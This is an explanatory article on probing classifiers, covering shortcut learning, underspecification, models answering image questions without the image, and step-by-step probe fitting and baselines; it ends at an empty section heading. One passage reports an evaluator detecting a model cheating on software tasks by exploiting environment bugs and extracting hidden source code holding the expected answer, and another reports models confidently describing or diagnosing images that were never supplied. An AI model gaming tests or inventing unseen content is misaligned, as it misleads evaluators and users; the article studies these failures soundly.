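# Why probing matters: checking what a neural network keeps when its task score is high

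## Tasks, intermediate steps and probes: the background

Probing is a method for finding out what a neural network holds internally while it processes an input. A researcher takes a trained network, records the numbers it computes on the way to its answers, and trains a much smaller model to predict some property of the input from those numbers. The method exists because ordinary testing can show that a model answers correctly, but not whether it has done what people think the task requires.

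Suppose a teacher gives a pupil twenty columns of figures to add up, and the pupil gets nineteen totals right. The pupil could have added the figures or copied from a neighbour who can add, and the mark would be the same. To predict how the pupil will do alone next week with new columns, the teacher needs more than the mark. She could check the pupil's rough paper for the running totals that someone adding up a column would need. Probing does roughly the same for a neural network, except that the network's intermediate work consists of thousands of numbers that nobody laid out for a reader.

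### How a network turns an input into an answer

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its input is a list of numbers, for example the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Mathematicians call such a list a vector. The network's first layer takes many different weighted sums of these numbers, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function (a common one replaces every negative value with zero), and so produces a new vector. The next layer does the same to that vector, and so on. In symbols, if $h_k$ is the vector that comes out of layer $k$, then

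$$h_k = \sigma(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the input, $W_k$ is a table of weights, $b_k$ is a list of constants and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. The numbers in $h_k$ are the layer's activations. The last layer turns the final vector into an answer, such as a probability for each kind of object that the photograph might show. Real designs add a good deal to this scheme, but they too pass vectors from layer to layer.

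Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, apply the same idea to text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the steps in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a common method cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then looks up a vector for each token. In the layers that follow, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier in the text into each token's vector. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Because the model has one vector per token at every layer, a researcher has to choose which layer and which position in the text to examine.

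The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The training procedure gives the network an example and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct output. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and repeats this a very large number of times. For an image classifier, the correct output is usually a label that a person supplied. For a language model in the main phase of training, it is the token that came next in the original text.

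This procedure does not describe the steps in between. The training data do not specify what layer five should compute, or that any layer should compute a running total or find the subject of a sentence. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) point out that a classifier's loss acts directly only on the last layer, and that any useful structure in earlier layers is a by-product. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it more generally: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

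Some recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but these written steps are also output. The model computes each word of them through the same layers, and the activations behind each word still come without labels.

Keller and Eisenmann borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr to describe what is missing. Marr held that a full account of any information-processing system has to cover the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Engineers chose a language model's training objective and can list every multiplication the hardware performs, but they do not have a description of the procedure that a person could follow.

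### The basic terms

Translation is a useful example for defining terms. Some older translation programs worked with grammatical structure explicitly. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the field, that a neural translation system that learns from pairs of sentences has no component that does this. Its developers therefore have no parser to inspect, but they can measure its *task score*, which is how often, or how closely, its outputs match the correct ones on a test set. A test set is a collection of examples kept out of training.

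A linguist might still expect the system to parse a sentence before translating it. An *intended subtask* is an intermediate step like this that people expect a model to carry out on the way to its answer, although nobody built it in. The value that the subtask would produce is an *intermediate variable*. For a parser, it might be the verb's subject. For the pupil, it is the running total after each figure. For a model that predicts where a planet will be next month, it might be the force acting on the planet.

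A model's *procedure* is the sequence of computations it uses to turn input into output. A *shortcut* is a procedure that gives the right output on most test inputs without performing the intended subtask. The pupil's copying is an example.

Researchers can inspect a network's *representation* of an input, which is the vector of activations at a given layer and position. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from these representations while the network's own weights stay frozen. In Belinkov's notation, the original network is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$ to an output $y$, and $f_l(x)$ is its representation of $x$ at layer $l$. The probe is a function $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$. In his example, the network judges whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion ($y$), and the probe predicts each word's part of speech, such as noun or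 verb ($z$). The network was never trained on $z$, so the researcher, who chooses the property, supplies a separate set of examples labelled with it.

Suppose the property is tense, and the inputs include "The dog barks" and "The dog barked". If a probe can predict the tense from the representation better than its baselines can (the simplest baseline always guesses the more common tense), then tense is *decodable* at that layer by that kind of probe. The difference between present-tense and past-tense inputs is a *retained distinction*. If no probe of that kind can predict the tense better than its baselines, then the network has merged the two groups at that layer, as far as such a probe can detect. Deciding which baselines are fair, and how much better than them a probe must do, is harder than this definition suggests.

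People who discuss probes easily slide between three different questions:

- Is the distinction present: can any probe, however complex, predict it from the representation?
- Is it easy to read: can a simple probe, such as one weighted sum of the activations, predict it?
- Is it used: does the output change as expected when someone changes the distinction inside the network?

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, distinguish between testing whether information is present in a network, how easily it can be read, and whether the network uses it. They argue that a researcher should choose the probe to suit the goal. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between presence and ease of reading by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of image data in hexadecimal code. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would let a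 person recognize the danger in time to escape. Information can also be easy to read without being used. For example, a pupil's rough paper could show every running total neatly even if the pupil copied the answers. Similarly, probe accuracy alone does not show that a network uses the information.

### Where the idea came from

Neuroscientists were training models to read brain activity well before anyone did the same with artificial networks. According to the paper that introduces *MVPA-Light*, a software toolbox for such analyses, brain-computer interfaces have used classifiers on electrical recordings from the scalp since at least the 1980s. The technique spread through cognitive neuroscience only in the late 2000s. A 2001 study of faces and objects by James Haxby and colleagues first made it popular. Haxby (2012), in *Multivariate pattern analysis of fMRI*, recalls that the study introduced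 the method later called multivariate pattern analysis. Cox and Savoy (2003), in *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"*, applied standard pattern-recognition methods to activity in the visual cortex.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen level of the blood in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use an imaginary experiment to explain how a classifier can be applied to these readings. On each of many trials, a person in a scanner looks at one of two patterns that differ only in the direction of their stripes. Each trial gives one reading per voxel, so with $N$ voxels each trial is a point in $N$-dimensional space. A linear classifier uses some of the trials to find a flat boundary between the points for the two directions. The researchers then count how often the boundary puts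 the remaining trials on the correct side. If it does so more often than chance, the activity in that region differs systematically between the two patterns. Older analyses averaged the activity over a whole region, which could hide such a difference.

A probe does the same thing with activations in place of voxels and sentences in place of stripes. The neuroscientists' disputes about decoding also apply to probes. Ritchie and colleagues, for example, argue that successful decoding is poor evidence about what the brain itself represents.

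Probing became common in artificial intelligence between 2015 and 2018, mostly among language researchers. By then they were representing words, and later whole sentences, as vectors, and they usually judged a vector by using it in a larger task and looking at the task score. Dissatisfaction with this practice motivated all the early probing papers.

In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) studied word embeddings, which are fixed vectors, one per word, that other programs look up. Earlier experiments, some of them his own, had shown that embeddings raised parsers' scores, most of all when the parser had no other information about word forms. The vectors therefore presumably held some grammatical information, but the parsers' scores did not show which kind. Köhn trained linear classifiers to predict a word's part of speech, case, gender, number or tense from its vector alone, using data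 from seven languages. Belinkov describes this paper and one by Gupta and colleagues from the same year as perhaps the earliest work of this type. Because both studies examined fixed vectors, neither yet looked at the layers of a running network.

Probing then moved from words to sentences. In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) wanted to know whether a model had composed the meaning of a sentence from its parts. They worried that a model could do well on the standard benchmark by picking up surface cues, so they proposed tests in which such cues would not help. In one test, a classifier has to determine from a sentence vector whether the professor is the one doing the recommending. The examples include both "the professor recommended the student" and "the student recommended the professor". These sentences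 contain the same words, so the classifier can separate them only if the vector also carries information about who did what to whom. The researchers also noted that their approach resembles the decoding of brain activity.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) argued that comparing sentence vectors by their scores on tasks such as sentiment classification and question answering was too coarse to show what information the vectors held. They examined three elementary properties of a sentence: its length, the words it contains and their order. Their premise was that if nobody can train a classifier to predict a property from the vector, then the vector does not encode that property, or at least not in a useful way.

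Alain and Bengio came to the same technique from image recognition in the same year. They wanted to know what the intermediate layers of a deep network contribute, which its final accuracy does not show. They fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, at every layer and compared the probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. As part of this comparison, they required that the measurement never influence the network, so they kept the training of the probes from changing its weights. Their probes predicted the same classes as the network did, and so measured how close each layer had come to the final answer. But they pointed out that a researcher could use any other labels to test whether any part of a model contains information about a chosen factor.

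Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, turned the approach into a standard set of tests. They were motivated by the problem that a system may correctly label a line from a film review as an opinion, yet it is hard to tell how it did so. They built ten tasks, each testing for one simple property of a sentence. These properties concern the sentence's surface, such as its length; its grammar, such as whether two neighbouring words have been swapped; or its meaning, such as the tense of the main verb. The tests work on any network that produces a vector for each sentence, so researchers could use them to compare very different designs.

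According to Barez and colleagues, work on probes flourished from 2016 to 2019 and left a large catalogue of properties that researchers could extract from activations. The basic set-up has changed little since then, although the networks have changed a great deal. *LPASS* (2025) applies probes to language models that look for security flaws in software. It describes the usual arrangement for a large language model, in which a linear probe after each layer takes that layer's activations as input and predicts a simple property, such as the number of lines in a piece of code. Researchers have used such probes to study false statements by language models and to reduce the models' tendency to agree with whatever a user believes.

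## Why a high score does not show how the answer was reached

The researchers who first probed networks were dissatisfied with task scores. Their complaint does not depend on any particular network, because it follows from the arithmetic of scoring. To score a model $f$ on a test set of $n$ inputs, a tester compares each output $f(x_i)$ with the correct output $y_i$ and counts the matches:

$$S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

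The term after the summation sign is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they do not. The formula includes the model's outputs but not the steps that led to them, so two procedures that give the same output on every test input get the same score, however different their steps are. If two procedures give different outputs on a share $e$ of the test inputs, their scores differ by at most $e$, since every other input adds the same amount to both. The scores are equal if each procedure is right on half of the inputs where they disagree.

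Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a shortcut gives the same answer as the intended rule on 950 of them. A model that applies only the shortcut scores 95% overall but gets the other 50 questions all wrong. A model that applies the intended rule but gives the wrong answer at random on one question in twenty also scores about 95% overall, and about 95% on those 50 questions. The overall score does not distinguish the two models. If the test left out those 50 questions, the shortcut model would score 100% and look better.

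Test sets often contain few or no questions that would expose a shortcut, because developers usually make them by setting aside a random part of the data they collected for training. The patterns that make a shortcut work in training are then present in the test too. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on more pictures of the same kind could not show which it used. When the researchers moved the objects, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to go by position.

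The training loss, like the score, depends only on the network's outputs, so training does not require the network to distinguish between two situations that call for the same output.

### A test that separates two procedures

The classic demonstration on a real task is *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which studied natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis). The usual data set, MNLI, has about 393,000 training examples. BERT, one of the best language models of the time, scored 84% on MNLI's test set after training on them.

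The researchers suspected that a model could get such a score with three crude rules, which they called heuristics. The broadest is to assume that a premise implies any sentence made up of words from that premise. Training on MNLI favors this rule, since 2,158 training examples support it and only 261 contradict it.

The HANS test set checks whether a model relies on any of three heuristics. It has 30 sentence templates, ten for each heuristic, with 1,000 examples generated from each template. The heuristic gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong one in the other half. There are two possible labels, so guessing would score 50%. The design also rules out some other explanations for a model's score. The nouns and verbs combine plausibly in either order, so a model can't reject a sentence as absurd, as it might with "the book read the student". Every verb also occurs at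 least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

| Heuristic: the premise implies... | Example of a wrong conclusion | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is right | BERT's accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
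| any complete clause or phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

The scores in the last column are far below chance, which is more informative than a score near 50%, because a model that was guessing would be right about half the time. BERT answered "implies" almost regardless of the sentence, as a model using the heuristics would. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", BERT was never right. The three other models in the study scored between 1% and 11% in the categories where the heuristics mislead.

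People find some of these sentences hard too, but their errors do not follow this pattern. Online workers were right on 75% of the examples where the hypothesis follows and 77% of those where it does not. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples from the same templates. The retrained model scored 100% in all six categories of HANS. Its score on the MNLI test set rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. Anyone who looked only at MNLI would have thought the two versions were practically the same, although the original failed nearly all the misleading examples and the retrained model solved them.

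HANS shows that BERT's answers match what the heuristics would give. This is good evidence about the procedure BERT uses, but it is limited because it still comes from outputs.

### Equal scores from the same training

Models trained on MNLI can have different faults, even when their scores are nearly equal. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On average, any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, so $e$ was about 0.07. But on the HANS examples that swap subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

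*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) returns to these 100 models and reports that one group used grammatical structure with some success, while the rest behaved much as if word order did not exist. Later work by Juneja and colleagues also found this division in the models' weights. If the loss is pictured as a landscape, where each possible setting of the weights has a height equal to its loss, the two groups lie in separate valleys. So a difference that barely affected the MNLI score could be found inside the networks.

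D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The model a developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights.

Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

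$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $N$ is the population, $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $\beta$ is the rate at which it spreads and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch it, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The early data fix this difference but not the two quantities in it. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$ days, the growth rate is 0.1 per day. With $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$ days, it is also 0.1 per day. Both settings fit the first weeks equally well. But if the epidemic runs its course, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak under the first setting and about 1.5% under the second.

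Large networks can also have nearly the same accuracy but give different answers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but any two of them disagreed, on average, on about 16% of the test images. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

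### Image questions without the image

These experiments used models that are now old and small, but the problem persists in current ones. The clearest cases come from multimodal models, which take both images and text as input. Developers measure how well such a model understands images by asking it questions about them, so the intended subtask is to extract the relevant facts from the image. A simple check is to ask the same questions without the image.

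*MMGist* (2026) reports a test in which five models from different companies were given only the text of questions that come with images. They answered 66.7% correctly on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge. Some of the questions can be answered from their wording alone, and others from facts that a language model has already learned.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. This figure does not subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. A model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions would keep 62.5% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese exam questions, also reports the chance level. Removing the visual evidence lowered accuracy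 by 21 points to 51.5%, compared with 25.9% for guessing, so the models kept somewhat more than half of their margin over chance. *VMMU* attributes this to knowledge of the subject and ruling out implausible options, rather than to models having seen the questions in training.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a more recent count, covering 4,751 questions about real images. For 2,190 of them (46%), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Each model may have scored lower than 46% on its own, since a question counts if any of the five answered it correctly.

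Asadi and colleagues also showed how well a model can score when it is trained to use a shortcut. They took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

A procedure that never uses the image can get much of the score, and in the X-ray case a top score, so the score is weak evidence that a model used the image. These results do not show that multimodal models ignore images when they have them, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that. Accuracy does rise when the image is present.

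### When the score depends on the route

Sometimes evaluators can see all or part of the procedure, and then they have to decide whether it counts. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, faced this decision in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR summarises its results as a 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

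METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. If METR counts these attempts as failures, as it usually does, it estimates the model's time horizon at about 11 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

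All three figures come from the same runs and differ only in how METR treats results the model reached by cheating. METR could make this choice because the model worked in many visible steps, including intermediate submissions, and because OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning. Even so, METR could reclassify only the cheating it had detected. An image classifier that relies on an object's position instead of its shape has no such steps to read, only activations.

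### Would better tests be enough?

HANS exposed the heuristics even though it is a behavioural test, which examines only outputs. One could therefore argue that researchers just need more tests like it and don't need to look inside networks.

Benchmark designers can close off a shortcut they know about. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) presents a benchmark of 522 visual tasks and reports a test in which a model attempted every task three times without the image. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times, so most of its successes were luck. A high score on this benchmark is therefore much better evidence that a model uses the image than a high score on a benchmark without this check.

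But each of these tests began with a guess about the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues suspected word overlap, so they wrote sentences where relying on it gives the wrong answer. If nobody thinks of an input on which two procedures give different answers, a test will include it only by accident. Testing every input is impossible, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ strings of twenty words.

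Models can still use a known shortcut on a test designed to exclude it. To find questions that do not need the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with asking the question without mentioning that the image was missing. GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess on all three benchmarks they tried, so the usual check misses some questions that the model can answer without the image. One of these benchmarks, MMMU-Pro, is a version of MMMU from which the designers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve. Three newer models, tested separately without images, still answered between 45% and 50% of its questions correctly.

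D'Amour and colleagues analysed a case where mathematics makes the difficulty exact. They considered networks with one hidden layer, of the form

$$f_W(x) = \theta^{\top}\sigma(Wx)$$

in which the first weights $W$ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the second weights $\theta$. When the network and the data set are both very large, any two random choices of $W$ lead to models with the same error on ordinary test data. But for each model there is a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error while barely affecting a second model with different random weights. The direction of the harmful shift depends on the first model's own $W$. A tester who has not looked at $W$ therefore has no way of knowing which shift to try. This is a worst case, since someone has to choose the shift in order to do harm, and real data may never move in that direction. It does show that equally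 good models can have different weak spots, and that one shifted test set will not find them all.

Behavioural tests also do not show why a model fails. BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects could mean that it did not represent which noun was the subject, or that it represented this but did not use it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, because earlier work had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects. If the information is missing, the network may need a different design or more training on language in general, whereas if it is present, examples that show its relevance may be enough. The retraining experiment only partly fits the second explanation. When the researchers left out of the retraining the examples in which a passive sentence does imply the hypothesis,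 BERT got every test example of that kind wrong, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

A researcher using a probe still has to guess which distinction to look for, but suitable inputs are easier to find than for a behavioural test. A behavioural test needs inputs on which the rival procedures give different final answers, and these may be rare or unknown. Ordinary data are usually enough for a probe, because they contain many inputs on which the intermediate variable takes different values. For instance, a researcher can look for the force on a planet inside a model whose predicted orbits are all accurate.

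### Does the procedure matter if the answers are right?

A more practical objection is that users want correct answers and have no reason to care how the network reaches them. This is reasonable for some uses. If a machine sorts the same parts under the same lighting every day, and someone checks a sample of its decisions, its past score is a good forecast of its future score. A score on held-out data supports this kind of forecast, about average performance on more data from the same source.

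People often collect the test data in one place and use the model in another. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia on X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token that appeared on the scans. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, recognizing the hospital was enough for fairly good predictions at the original hospitals, even though the system had learned little about what pneumonia looks like.

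D'Amour and colleagues found a related problem in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data than on the standard test. A clinic with such a camera could not have used the standard scores to choose a suitable copy.

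How a network reaches its answers also matters when it is reused for a new task. A pupil who copied the totals instead of adding up the columns has to start again when asked to work out an average. Developers often train a large network once on general text and then adapt it to many purposes. D'Amour and colleagues trained five BERT models from scratch in the same way and adapted each of them twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their judgements and people's. They differed much more in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and it depended partly on which of the five networks a model came from. A developer who reuses a network therefore also takes on tendencies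 that its score on the new task may not reveal.

Finally, a record of right answers is not enough for people to know when they can trust a model. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose medical images that did not exist, it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or declined to answer. If an upload fails in a clinic, a model that behaves like this may return a diagnosis instead of an error message. Reading the model's explanation may not help the doctor notice, since the text-only model that did so well on chest X-rays also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's.

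## How a probe tests for a distinction, step by step

A probing experiment tests whether a network keeps a distinction, such as the tense of a sentence. The researcher names the distinction, collects labelled inputs, records the network's activations on them, fits a probe to the activations, scores it on new inputs, compares the score with baselines, and then tries other layers.

### Naming the distinction and collecting inputs

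The distinction has to be precise enough for every input to get exactly one label. "Tense" is too vague, because "She says that he left" contains a present and a past verb. Conneau and colleagues therefore used the tense of the main verb, which they took from an automatic parser. One of them checked 200 labels by hand and found 85% correct, so a probe that always recognized the true tense would have scored only about 85%.

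The two groups of inputs should also be alike in other respects. If the past-tense sentences are longer, for example, a probe can succeed by detecting length. Conneau and colleagues used equal numbers of present and past sentences. No main verb form from the training sentences appeared in the test sentences, so the probe could not succeed just by memorizing that "barked" is past. It could still use the other verbs in a sentence, since the main verb had the sentence's most common tense in 95.2% of the test sentences.

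Some confounds are harder to spot. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, represents true and false statements differently. Many of their statements had the form "The city of Paris is in France". True statements of this form are also more probable as text, and the correlation between truth and the log probability that the largest model gave the statement was 0.85. A probe trained on these statements could therefore detect probable text instead of truth. To address this, Marks and Tegmark added negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", for which the correlation was −0.63. They also trained probes on text that made no factual claims and differed only in how probable its last token was, to check whether these probes could also separate true statements from false ones.

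### Recording the activations

The researcher runs each input through the frozen network and saves the activations at the chosen layer and position. For $n$ inputs with $d$ activations each, this gives a table with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Fitting the probe requires only this table and the labels. Saving the table saves time, because fitting a probe usually takes many passes over the data. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through the image classifier ResNet-50, but could read saved activations from disk at 6,000 per second.

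### Fitting the probe

For a distinction between two classes, the usual probe is logistic regression. From a vector of activations $h$, it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the input belongs to the first class, for example past tense. The vector $w$ holds one weight for each activation, $w \cdot h$ is the weighted sum $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ (the sigmoid) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The probe therefore classifies the input as past tense whenever $w \cdot h + b$ is positive.

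Fitting the probe means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimize the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[z_i \ln p_i + (1 - z_i)\ln(1 - p_i)\big]$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is past and 0 if it is present, and $p_i$ is the probe's probability for that input. A probe that always gives $p = 0.5$ has a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The loss approaches zero as the probabilities approach the correct labels. Alain and Bengio point out that this minimization problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor solution that only looks best locally.

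A simpler method needs no fitting. The researcher averages the vectors of each class and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ is the mean vector of the past-tense inputs, $\mu^{-}$ is the mean vector of the present-tense inputs, and $\theta$ is the difference-of-means direction. To classify a new input, the researcher checks whether $\theta \cdot h$ is above a threshold, such as the value halfway between the two means.

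### An example to check by hand

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and six sentences produce these vectors:

| Sentence length | Present tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Short | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Medium | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Long | (4, 4) | (6, 4) |

In this invented network, past tense adds (2, 0) to the vector and each step up in length adds (2, 2).

The mean of the past vectors is (4, 2) and the mean of the present vectors is (2, 2), so $\theta = (2, 0)$. The point halfway between the means is (3, 2), so the probe labels a sentence "past" if its first activation is greater than 3. It labels four of the six sentences correctly and mislabels the short past sentence and the long present one.

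Logistic regression can classify all six sentences correctly. With $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = -1$, the sum $w \cdot h + b$ is 1 for every past sentence and −1 for every present sentence. The probabilities of "past" are then 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss is 0.31. Doubling $w$ and $b$ lowers the loss to 0.13. Scaling them up further always lowers it more, so researchers usually add a penalty for large weights.

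The difference of means classifies these sentences worse, but it recovers exactly what past tense adds to the vector. Adding (2, 0) to any present sentence in the table gives the past sentence of the same length. The logistic direction (1, −1) is (2, 0) minus (1, 1), so moving along it also makes the sentence half a step shorter. Marks and Tegmark describe this weakness of logistic regression, whose direction tilts to avoid interference from other features. In their experiments, the difference of means was about as accurate as logistic regression, with a correction for such interference when the test data came from the same source as the training data. Changing the activations along the difference-of-means direction also affected the model's outputs more.

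The example also shows why it matters to balance sentence length across the two tenses. Without the short past sentence and the long present one, the means would be (5, 3) and (1, 1), and $\theta$ would be (4, 2). Length would account for half of the first number and all of the second.

### Probing for a number

If the property is a number, such as a running total or a latitude, the probe predicts it directly as $\hat{z} = w \cdot h + b$. Researchers usually choose the weights that minimize the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, which is called ridge regression. They then report

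$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \hat{z}_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

where $z_i$ is the true value, $\hat{z}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{z}$ the mean of the true values. If the true values are 2, 4 and 6 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 5, the squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 8, so $R^2$ is 0.75. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the mean gives 0. On new data, a bad probe can score below 0.

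Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used ridge regression to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Llama-2's activations on the places' names. Their data set had 39,585 places from around the world. For the largest model, $R^2$ on held-out places was 0.91.

### Scoring the probe and comparing it with baselines

A probe's accuracy on its own training data means little, because a linear probe on $d$ activations can fit any labels for almost any set of up to $d + 1$ inputs. The largest Llama-2 model has 8,192 activations per position at each layer, so a researcher could label 8,000 sentences by tossing a coin and still find a probe that got all of them right. The researcher would have to test the probe on new sentences to discover that it can't predict their labels.

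Sometimes a random selection of held-out inputs is not enough either. Gurnee and Tegmark realized that a model might hold only the country of each place, while the probe learned each country's coordinates from the training labels. So they left out one whole country at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when a place's country was left out of the training data. That is still far better than chance, so the probe had learned more than a list of countries. But it tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark treat the result as weak evidence, since the model could also hold regions that cross borders.

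A network with random weights is often a more demanding baseline than always guessing the most common class. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained digit-recognition network and found that the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers. Belinkov also recommends setting an upper bound, for example by training a separate model to predict the property directly from the input. Other controls, such as training the probe on arbitrary labels, test whether its accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the network's representations.

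Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines the two kinds of comparison for $R^2$. The floor is the best $R^2$ that simple inputs allow, and the ceiling is the best that the full input allows. Garg then calculates how far the probe gets from one to the other:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg applied this to small networks that estimate an effect from the results of several studies. To weight the studies properly, a network has to infer how much the true effect varies between them, so Garg probed for a quantity that depends on this variation. For the largest network, $R^2$ was 0.64 on data like the training data and 0.40 on data where random error within the studies mattered more. The ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so $U$ went from 0.78 to 0.82. The $R^2$ was therefore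 lower because less can be inferred about the variation from the new data, not because the representation was worse.

### Active and passive sentences: a full study

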